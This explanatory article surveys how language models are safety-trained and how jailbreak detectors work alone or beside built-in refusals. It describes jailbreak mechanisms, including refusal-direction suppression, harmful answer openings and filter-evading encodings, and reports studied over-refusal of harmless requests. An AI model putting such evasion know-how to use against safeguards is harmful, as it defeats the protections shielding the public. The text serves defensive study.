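# Jailbreak detection and safety training in language models: working with or replacing built-in refusals

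## Safety training, jailbreak detectors and the ways to combine them

Large language models learn from text that covers both harmful and useful subjects, so they can help with either. To limit harmful help, developers change the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests (safety training), and they add detectors that block attempts to get around those refusals. The two are often used together. Some detectors work only because the underlying model has learned to refuse, while others guard models that barely refuse at all. This difference matters most when either the safety training or the detector fails.

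### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method of safety training is imitation, in which a developer pairs harmful requests with polite refusals, mixes these pairs into a much larger set of ordinary questions and good answers, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives each target answer a higher probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,000 ordinary pairs and only 1,000 harmful requests, with refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o. So few can be enough because training on one request also makes the same answer more likely for other requests, roughly in proportion to their similarity. Two requests count as similar here if training on them would push the weights in the same direction.

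Refusals also spread to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. "How to kill a python process" is a question about stopping a program, but it looks enough like a violent request to make the model more likely to refuse it. Lu and colleagues tracked harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful through training, and saw refusals of both rise together. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, whether the model or a detector does it.

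Imitation shows the model only good answers, whereas preference methods give it a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt and train it to favour the chosen one. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compare a preference method with plain imitation, and with imitation of answers that first reason about whether the request is harmful. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training rewards the better ones. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases the reward on human annotators' ratings. Safety alone makes a poor reward, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, therefore train on harmful and harmless prompts together, with a reward for helpfulness on the harmless ones.

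OpenAI's practice combines imitation and reinforcement. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it, a reasoning model first answers safety-related prompts with the written policy in front of it, and a judge model throws out the unsafe answers. The new model then learns to produce the remaining answers, and the reasoning behind them, from the prompt alone. Reinforcement learning follows. Under the older scheme the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5 the company changed it to

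r = h × s

where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A complete set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness, but with a safety score of 0 it earns nothing. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe and earns little. A refusal that points to something useful, or a general answer without the dangerous detail, earns more than either. A model trained this way has less reason to refuse flatly, which becomes awkward for any detector that counts refusals.

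Safety training of any kind changes how likely a model is to refuse a request, but it does not guarantee a refusal. Because a model picks its words partly at random, it may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safeguarded system to give help that its developer meant it to withhold. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, attribute models' vulnerability to a tension between training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they build jailbreaks themselves and train the model to refuse them. But this training needs specific examples, so developers must keep responding as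 attackers find new jailbreaks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is a large part of the case for adding safeguards outside the model.

### Where a detector can act

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the path of a request through a guarded system as one formula:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The formula is read from the inside out. The inner filter receives the prompt, P, and either passes it on unchanged or blocks it, perhaps with a stock message. The language model, LLM, then turns the prompt into an answer. In the formula, a refusal by the model counts as one of its possible answers. The outer filter checks the answer and either releases it or holds it back. To succeed, a jailbreak must get past both filters and produce an answer that a separate judge model decides serves the harmful goal.

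The formula has no slot for a detector that works inside the model while it runs. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak detectors, include that position along with the other two. Each has its price:

- Before the model, a detector can stop a request before the model spends any computation on it. It has only the prompt to go on, and a prompt can hide its purpose.
- Inside the model, a detector has the model's own processing of the request as evidence. It needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for a closed commercial model.
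- After the model, a detector has the answer itself, so it matters less how the prompt was dressed up. The user may have to wait for the check.

Some output filters evaluate the prompt and the answer together, because a list of quantities may look harmless without the question.

External classifiers are separate models that read prompts, answers or both. An activation probe is much smaller and uses the protected model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In its simplest form, the probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers as a score for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that combines a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with external classifiers that read the whole exchange.

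A probe inside the model may respond to dangerous subject matter or to the model's tendency to refuse, so knowing where a detector sits is not enough to know what it detects. Only a probe that responds to the tendency to refuse depends on safety training having worked. When a detector blocks a request, the developer can log it for review or send it to a less capable model (a fallback) instead of returning a refusal message.

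### Four rates, from one set of counts

Suppose a developer puts an input detector in front of a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and tests the combined system on 200 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 harmless requests. The counts below are invented.

| Outcome | Harmful attempts (200) | Harmless requests (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector blocks the request | 150 | 20 |
| Detector passes it, model refuses | 30 | 40 |
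| Detector passes it, model answers | 20 | 940 |

The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that get a harmful answer. If all 20 answers in the harmful column are harmful, it is 20/200, or 10%. The detection rate is the share of harmful attempts that the detector catches, here 150/200, or 75%. The detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks, 20/1,000, or 2%. Over-refusal for the whole system also includes the 40 harmless requests that the model declined, which brings it to 60/1,000, or 6%. Measuring only the detector would miss two thirds of these refusals.

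These counts don't measure the detector's contribution, because the 150 blocked attempts never reached the model, which might have refused nearly all of them anyway, or hardly any. A tester has to run the same attempts against the model without the detector to find out, so Xin and colleagues report that figure next to their detection rates.

Most detectors produce a score, and published rates also depend on the cut-off the developer chooses for blocking. A detector that blocked everything would have a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same cut-off. The false positive rate depends on the harmless requests in the test, because those written to look dangerous are harder to classify correctly than everyday chat. Xin and colleagues pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic.

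Papers also measure attack success differently. Luo and Han point out that some average over all attempts, while others count a harmful goal as reached if any attempt succeeds. If an attacker tries each of 100 goals ten times and exactly one attempt per goal succeeds, the attack success rate is 10% by the first method and 100% by the second. The judge that decides which answers are harmful makes mistakes too.

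### Three designs

Two requests show how the designs differ. One is a jailbreak attempt to get instructions for making a nerve agent, and the other is the question about the python process.

#### A detector that relies on the model's refusals

A refusal-based detector takes its signal from the protected model's own tendency to refuse. The model case is Gradient Cuff, which Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, built on the observation that a jailbroken model still refuses some of the time. The detector has the model answer the same prompt several times, out of the user's sight, and checks each answer for stock phrases of refusal. It then computes

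f = 1 − (number of refusals ÷ number of answers)

and blocks the request if f is below 0.5, that is, if more than half of the answers are refusals. A request that passes goes through a further check. The detector makes small random changes to the numerical form of the prompt and estimates how steeply f changes in response. Hu and colleagues found the slope to be steeper for harmful prompts, so a slope above a threshold also leads to a block. They set the threshold on harmless prompts, to keep the share of these that the system refuses under a chosen limit such as 5%. All this costs computation: with ten answers per round and nine random changes, the model writes a hundred answers before the user gets one, though it can write many of them in parallel.

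If the model refuses the nerve agent request in seven answers out of ten, f, the share of answers that aren't refusals, is 0.3 and the detector blocks the request. Without the detector, a single try would have had a three in ten chance of success. If a better jailbreak reduces the refusals to two in ten, f is 0.8 and the decision depends on the slope. The python question normally draws no refusals, so f is 1, and the user gets an answer if the slope is shallow. In a model that over-refuses, however, six answers in ten to that question might be refusals. Without the detector, the user could simply ask again. With it, the question will be blocked on most tries, so the detector makes the model's mistaken refusals harder to get around as well as its correct ones.

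If a jailbreak removed every trace of the model's refusal, this kind of detector would have nothing to detect. Whether jailbreaks do that is an empirical question. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for traces inside the model, in activation patterns that often persist after the visible refusal has gone. The move away from flat refusals creates a separate problem. The cautious partial answers that OpenAI now rewards may contain no stock refusal phrases, and a detector that counts such phrases would presumably classify these answers as compliance.

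#### An external classifier beside a model that refuses

A developer can keep a model's safety training and add a separately trained classifier. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) argues that safety training gives a model basic, generic safety, and that most applications need a further layer of protection. Safety engineers use the term "defence in depth" for having several independent safeguards, so that others remain in place if one fails.

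The nerve agent request now goes through up to three checks. The input classifier may block it. If the classifier misses it, the model may still refuse, and if the model answers, an output classifier may block the answer. The python question goes through the same checks, and any of them can block it by mistake. Extra layers can therefore increase over-refusal even as they reduce attack success, unless the developer makes one layer less strict to compensate for adding another.

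The benefit of this design depends on what the model does with the requests that the detector misses. If the model refuses most of them, the pair is much stronger than either part, but if the jailbreaks that get past the classifier largely get past the model too, the second layer adds little. Defence in depth requires independent layers, and two systems that learned from similar examples may not be independent.

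#### A detector in place of the model's refusals

A substitute safeguard provides the protection when the model's own refusals are absent, weak or not relied on. It can use exactly the same software as the previous design. One reason to choose this arrangement is convenience. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) presents external detectors as a practical alternative to safety training, which requires modifying the model and takes substantial resources to update after release. Another reason is that the model's refusals may have weakened. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) studies models that became more likely to carry out harmful tasks after further training to act as agents, which use tools to complete tasks step by step. In one of its experiments, external classifiers read the start of each task and reject those they classify as unsafe.

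If the classifier recognises the nerve agent request, the user gets nothing, but if it misses the request, the model most likely complies. The python question fares rather well, because the model will not refuse it and only the classifier can block it by mistake. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots and similar systems, lists as an advantage of external detectors that they do not change how safe instructions are handled. This is true only of the instructions they let through, since a false positive still blocks a safe instruction.

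In this design, the detector replaces the model's built-in refusals, so the model has no trained refusal to fall back on when the detector misses a jailbreak. The developer has to ask whether one detector can be good enough alone, even against people who know it is the only safeguard, and what would limit the damage after a miss.

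## What theory says about one safeguard and two

Suppose a safety-trained model complies with a fifth of jailbreak attempts, and a detector in front of it misses a tenth. A harmful answer reaches the user only when both fail on the same attempt. How often that happens depends on the two rates and on how correlated the failures are, which developers seldom know. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that security researchers routinely recommended stacking safeguards without having measured that correlation for any pair.

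### When both safeguards fail

Let a be the probability that the model wrongly complies, and b the probability that the detector misses. If the failures were unrelated, they would coincide with probability ab. If they are related, the joint probability differs from ab by an amount that statisticians call the covariance. The correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two failures. An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so multiplying back gives

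P(both fail) = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

For a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, ab is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12.

| Correlation r | Both fail | Share of the detector's misses that the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 80% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 100% |

The detector alone lets through 10% of jailbreaks. Adding the model's refusals reduces this to 2% if the two safeguards' misses are uncorrelated, but only to 8% if r = 0.5. In the second case, the model still refuses four in five jailbreaks overall, but it answers four in five of those that the detector misses. With these miss rates, r can't exceed 0.67, where the model complies with everything the detector misses and its refusals add nothing. Only safeguards with equal miss rates can reach r = 1. With a substitute safeguard, the model has no refusals of its own, so a is 1, the second term is zero and the joint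 rate is b.

A worse detector can therefore be the better addition. One that misses 20% of attempts but fails independently of the model gives a joint failure rate of 4%, half the rate with the 10% detector at r = 0.5. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to research priorities, arguing that a technique that fails in unusual circumstances can deserve more effort than a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Their extreme case is ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

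The failures of two safeguards can be correlated even if neither safeguard affects the other. For example, 80% of attempts might be crude and 20% skilled. The detector catches every crude attempt and half of the skilled ones, while the model complies with 5% of the crude attempts and 80% of the skilled ones. Within each group, the two fail independently. But over all attempts, the model complies with 20%, the detector misses 10% and both fail on 8%, so the correlation r between their failures is 0.5.

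Something like this happens in practice. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards one at a time on Vicuna-7B, a weakly safety-trained model from 2023, and some harmful requests easily got through nearly all of them. Controlling for how readily the model complied with each request when no safeguard was added removed 71% of the association between safeguards (leaving out the one safeguard that blocked almost everything). On Llama 2, which refuses far more, the figure was 34%.

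Shared origins probably also raise r. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence from many pairs of AI models that their errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which is a reason to expect r above zero when a guard and the model it protects share an origin. A refusal-based detector is even more closely related to the model it protects.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared combining two different kinds of safeguard with combining two of the same kind. The safeguards had to stop harmful actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database. Hand-written text rules missed 13.4% of 560 such actions, and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would together have missed 1.1% if independent, but they missed 5.2%, which puts r at about 0.43.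 Judges from different companies were no more independent than judges from the same company. No attacker adapted to the safeguards in these tests, and on another team's collection of risky code, the rules' and judges' misses overlapped much more.

The formula also assumes that both safeguards receive the same input and that neither changes the other's input. In a real system, they run in sequence and may interfere with each other. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of their safeguards combined in one system, 57% of harmful requests got through, compared with the 47% they would have predicted from testing each safeguard separately.

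### Harmless requests, rare misuse and repeated tries

False positives combine the other way round, since a harmless request fails if either safeguard blocks it. If the detector blocks 2% of harmless requests and the model alone would refuse 4%, the pair turns away 5.9% if the errors are independent, but only 4% if the model also refuses everything the detector blocks, so correlation helps here. The seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested rejected many of the same harmless prompts. When each was tested alone, 60% of the prompts were rejected by at least one safeguard, compared with the 81% expected if the errors were independent. But all seven together rejected 83%. Two of them changed the model's input, which caused refusals that none of the seven had caused alone.

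When misuse is rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 9% of its flags (95 of roughly 1,095) are therefore correct.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent crime, states the general rule using the ratio of how likely a tool is to flag a true case to how likely it is to flag a false one. If one case in 100 is real, the ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be right. If one in 10,000 is real, it must be at least 9,999, and the imaginary detector's ratio is 950. A test set with a higher share of misuse hides the problem. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors that try to predict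 unethical actions, adjusts its results to a world where 8% of cases are bad. At that rate, about 99% of the imaginary detector's flags would be right.

A second detector can help here if the developer blocks only what both flag. About one in 12 of the requests flagged by the first detector is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 of all requests. If the second detector flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, independently of the first, that leaves 90 correct flags and 10 mistaken ones per million requests. But the pair catches 90% of misuse, while the first detector alone catches 95%.

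Attackers can also try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 2% joint rate, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding within ten tries and a 64% chance within fifty. At 8%, the chance within ten tries is 57%. These figures assume that tries are independent, which is doubtful because one attacker's tries tend to resemble each other. In the example with crude and skilled attempts, suppose each attacker is always one or the other. Crude attackers never succeed, while skilled ones succeed on 40% of tries. After ten tries, nearly every skilled attacker has succeeded, but they make up only about 20% of all attackers, so the overall share is well below 57%.

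The developer can reduce an attacker's number of tries by suspending an account at its first flag. If the safeguards' failures are uncorrelated, the attacker would have about a 2% chance of succeeding before suspension, however patient they are (0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.9)). But if 91% of flags are wrong, most suspended accounts will belong to innocent people. A determined attacker may also come back under another name.

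Small tests give little information about such risks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends the formula to queries of varying risk and calculates the chance that at least one of n queries crosses a chosen danger threshold. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how often especially bad queries would appear in use, including when the test set contained none.

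### Why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work on safety-trained models. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals are mostly compatible. When a prompt puts them in conflict, the model can respond unsafely, because training trades the goals off instead of ranking them.

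The other reason is mismatched generalization. A model gets its abilities from an enormous and varied body of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. So it can understand some requests that look nothing like those it learned to refuse, and it treats them as ordinary.

Together, attacks built on these ideas got harmful answers from GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests. Those models date from 2023, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that mismatched generalization persists.

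Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models to solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, which size does not change. Mismatched generalization may even get worse, because a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. Some of their attacks worked on GPT-4 but not on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lacked the ability to process them.

The two causes suggest different values of r. Nobody trains an external classifier to be helpful to the user, so a prompt that exploits the model's helpfulness is less likely to work on it, and the two safeguards' failures should be fairly independent. Mismatched generalization is more worrying because a classifier trained on similar examples may have the same gaps, and one that is weaker than the model may be unable to interpret the request.

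### Does a detector have to match the model?

Wei and colleagues concluded from this last possibility that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called "safety-capability parity". Otherwise, they argued, attackers will use whatever the model understands and the safeguard doesn't. If they are right, a small classifier is unlikely to protect a large model well.

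Alotaibi and Ahmed's results mostly fit the claim. A simple probe on Vicuna's middle layer caught 89% of plainly worded harmful requests, but none of the prompts that an attack had adapted to the probe. A much larger guard model blocked 96% of the prompts adapted to that guard and cut attack success from 74% to 3%, though a second kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time. But the guard had 8 billion parameters, slightly more than the model it protected, so its success doesn't show that a small classifier can protect a large model.

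Yang's rules are a better challenge to parity. They are 174 text patterns that match text without interpreting it. When Yang added them to four groups of three AI judges, they caught a total of 86 harmful actions that the judges had let through. Adding a fourth judge instead caught 22. The gap narrows to 31 against 21 if sending an action to a human reviewer counts as stopping it. On their own, the rules performed poorly, missing 53% of harmful actions in an area they had not been written for.

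Requiring a detector to be as capable as the model seems reasonable when the detector has to work alone, but seems a poor way to choose what to add to existing safeguards. Even a lone detector may need much less ability than the model, because recognising a request for nerve agent instructions is easier than writing the instructions. A developer can also block anything the detector cannot interpret, although this causes more false positives. A proper test of the requirement needs a small classifier, a much larger model and attackers who know about both.

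### What the impossibility proofs cover

Several papers prove that a safeguard of some kind cannot be perfect. For safety training, the best-known result is from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes the weight α small. A prompt then shifts the weights, much as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Wolf and colleagues proved that if α is above zero, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as P₋. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

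(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

β measures how distinguishable the two components are, and ε is how close the model's behaviour comes to that of P₋. The required prompt gets longer as the model gets safer, but only logarithmically. Making α a thousand times smaller adds about 6.9 to the bracket. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 for two behaviours in Llama models, so that reduction would lengthen the prompt by less than one and a half sentences. Generating n answers and releasing the best-behaved one adds only log n to the bracket.

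The proof holds only if the mixture fairly describes a real model, and nobody can extract the components to check. Wolf and colleagues used specially trained models as stand-ins for them, and tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not dangerous expertise. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes a behaviour completely, or if the developer keeps prompts shorter than the length it requires. It also doesn't include a separate detector, so it doesn't show that these prompts would get past one.

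*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters. The theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour falls in a forbidden class, so no filter can perfectly separate malicious programs from harmless ones. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory, so they add a second proof for outputs of limited length. It shows that if a model can express an answer in a form that the user can decode and the filter can't, a filter that sees only the output must allow everything or block everything.

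The second proof assumes a model that follows complicated instructions without error, and it doesn't apply to filters that read the prompt and the answer together. Neither proof covers detectors that read the model's internal activations, though Glukhov and colleagues doubt that such detectors could offer guarantees either.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce any text, a filter can block everything forbidden and allow everything else if and only if some algorithm can decide what is forbidden. An algorithm can check text for banned phrases, but none can decide for every program whether it does harm when run, so any filter that blocks all harmful programs must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. Built-in safety has a similar limit. For some policies, a model that never produces a forbidden output must also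 be unable to produce infinitely many permitted ones. Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of actual use, and Amer and colleagues stress that their proof sets no minimum for the average error rate.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked instead what a filter can do with limited time. They used time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic technique that seals a message so that opening it takes a fixed amount of computation. Assuming such puzzles are secure, they proved that there can be a model with harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. Each of these prompts hides its request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

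Real filters have to be fast. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes them as deciding quickly from a fairly shallow analysis, while the model may reason at length. But Ball and colleagues had to construct a special model for the proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts.

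Ball and colleagues prove another theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. It assumes that harm is very hard to recognise in the answer. They note that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Harm is probably easier to recognise in instructions for making a nerve agent than in a business plan that quietly discriminates against some customers.

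These results rule out guarantees, but they don't give values for a, b or r, so a particular safeguard might fail on one attempt in ten or one in a million.

### Safety inside the model or beside it

Ball and colleagues take their theorems as an argument for safety inside the model, and say that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. The model has to understand a request to answer it, so it is at least in a position to refuse, even when a quick filter would not flag the request. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes the related point that external guards miss the evidence inside the model. But this supports reading the model's activations, which a developer can do without relying on the model's refusals.

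The weakness of the built-in approach is that a model can understand a harmful request and still comply, as happens in mismatched generalization. Ball and colleagues prove nothing about whether safety training would succeed where filters fail. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to build in human values from the start of training instead of adding them at the end.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for separate safety modules in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. Engineers can verify and update a module without changing the model, and can combine modules that handle different kinds of failure. Most importantly, a module can intervene between the model's decision and its execution, so something can still stop the action if training fails.

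This argument is stronger for robots than for text. A module can measure the force of a robot arm and cut the power whatever the model outputs, and Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on a defined set of actions perfectly if it sees each action and can stop it. A text classifier also stands between the model and the user, but it has to classify text by its meaning, so an attacker can get past it with text that it misclassifies. Ball and colleagues point out that if the classifier is made as capable as the model, someone then has to make the classifier safe, and it is unclear why the developer wouldn't use it in place of the untrusted model.

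A defender of modules can answer that a classifier has one narrow task and doesn't also have to help a user, which removes one of the two causes of failure that Wei and colleagues identified. The case for modules also doesn't require a model without safety training. Kim and colleagues accept that training improves a model's typical behaviour, but object to making it the last line of defence.

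## What studies of model internals show about refusal

When a safety-trained model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. A detector that reads the model's activations can help only in the second case, where the activations contain information about the harm. Researchers try to distinguish the two cases by recording activations while a model processes a request. They work with open models, mostly much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

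### Refusal as a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. The list works like a set of coordinates, so it places the token at a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of changes to the numbers. Researchers usually find one by subtraction:

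r = (average activations on harmful prompts) − (average activations on harmless prompts)

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then r, the difference between these averages, is (4, 0). A probe can use the numbers in r as the weights in its sum, so only the first activation affects the score. A prompt at (4, 7) scores 16, while the average harmless prompt scores 4.

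Such scores can show that harmful prompts look different inside the model, but not that the difference causes refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested for causation by changing the activations. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, using activations at the formatting tokens that follow the user's request, and kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on other prompts. When they added this direction to a model's activations, the model refused harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they suppressed the direction, models answered most harmful requests. Both effects appeared in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. "Mediated" in the title means that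 a model's refusals depend on this direction and that activity along it is enough to produce one.

A single direction probably doesn't fully explain refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) found backup features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. But if most of the refusal signal lies along one direction, a detector can read it with very little computation, and a jailbreak mainly has to suppress that direction.

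### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 and Gemma models with and without safety training. The safety-trained Llama 2 7B began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing seldom go on to help, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing how the model began its answers.

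The safety-trained models had apparently taken this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the two versions' predictions at each position in a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two versions give to a possible next token, and the sum runs over all such tokens. D is zero where the versions agree. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

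Training methods encourage models to concentrate refusal in the first few words of a response. People who write example refusals refuse at once, so the examples contain no answers that start harmfully and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuations that would be penalised. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original predictions, which favours making a few changes where they have the most influence.

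Refusal is fragile because a model that starts an answer without refusing has little tendency to refuse later. When Qi and colleagues gave safety-trained models the beginning of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the beginning got longer. Random word choice can also produce an opening without a refusal, which helps explain why repeated tries sometimes succeed.

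Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It proposes having the model write an assessment and a decision before the answer, which extends the effect of training across the assessment. OpenAI's reasoning models also reason about a request before they answer, so their refusals may be less shallow than those of Llama 2.

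Detectors that count refusals, such as Gradient Cuff, rely on the part of the answer where safety training is concentrated. Activations might provide a more durable signal if models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

### Harm registered, request answered

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. The informative cases were those in which a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, they resembled those for other requests that the model answered.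 The activations therefore reflected mostly harmfulness at the first position and what the model was about to do at the second.

Subtracting averages at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and requested the answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's usual "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

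A reader of the online write-up *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words that express refusal. This explanation fits Qi and colleagues' finding about opening words, but it also means that the direction may represent something narrower than a decision not to help.

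Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Zhao and colleagues used this finding to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. They tested it on prompts that had already jailbroken the model, so the results measure what it adds to the model's own refusals. On Qwen2, they report that it caught 75% of successful persuasion-based jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3, an external classifier from Meta, caught 17.8%. This was the most favourable comparison, and the two were closer on other jailbreaks. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had refused, which a detector based on the refusal signal would wrongly flag.

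Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of harm, while the refusal direction is more consistent, so harmfulness may be harder to read than refusal. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an open model family, likewise found related but distinct directions for different harms. It also warns that a direction can track vocabulary or sentence structure instead of meaning and still score well on test prompts that resemble the training prompts.

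### Signals that appear during the answer

Some jailbreaks also suppress a model's internal harm signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three kinds of jailbreak. One kind suppressed only the refusal signal, another suppressed only the harm signal, and a third, which disguises the request, suppressed both. Over the first 32 tokens of the answer, the harm signal was strong for the first two kinds, even where it had been missing from the prompt, but the models continued to produce harmful text. For disguised requests, the harm signal stayed weak.

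This is a reason to run a probe during the answer as well as on the prompt. But *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, in which a probe trained on prompts fell to slightly above chance once the answer had begun with compliant words. The results may differ because this probe relied on the signal as it appears in prompts, while Chua and colleagues derived new directions from the answers. However, the old and new harmfulness directions were similar in the layers they used, so this explanation is uncertain.

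Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tracked refusal through the answer without reading activations. At each token, they compared the scores the model gave to words typical of compliance and of refusal. They tested four models and three kinds of jailbreak, with 60 harmful prompts for each combination. One kind of jailbreak succeeded 55% of the time on Llama and 58% on Qwen, but the scores changed over the answer in clearly different ways in the two models. Attack success rates alone don't show whether the refusal signal appeared and then faded, came too late or never appeared.

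Park and colleagues used the timing of the refusal signal to decide when to stop an answer. This reduced average attack success from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on plainly worded harmless requests. But the whole improvement came from two of the three kinds of jailbreak. The rule can stop an answer only if the refusal signal appears, and it made no difference for any of the four models on attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

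### The refusal trajectory

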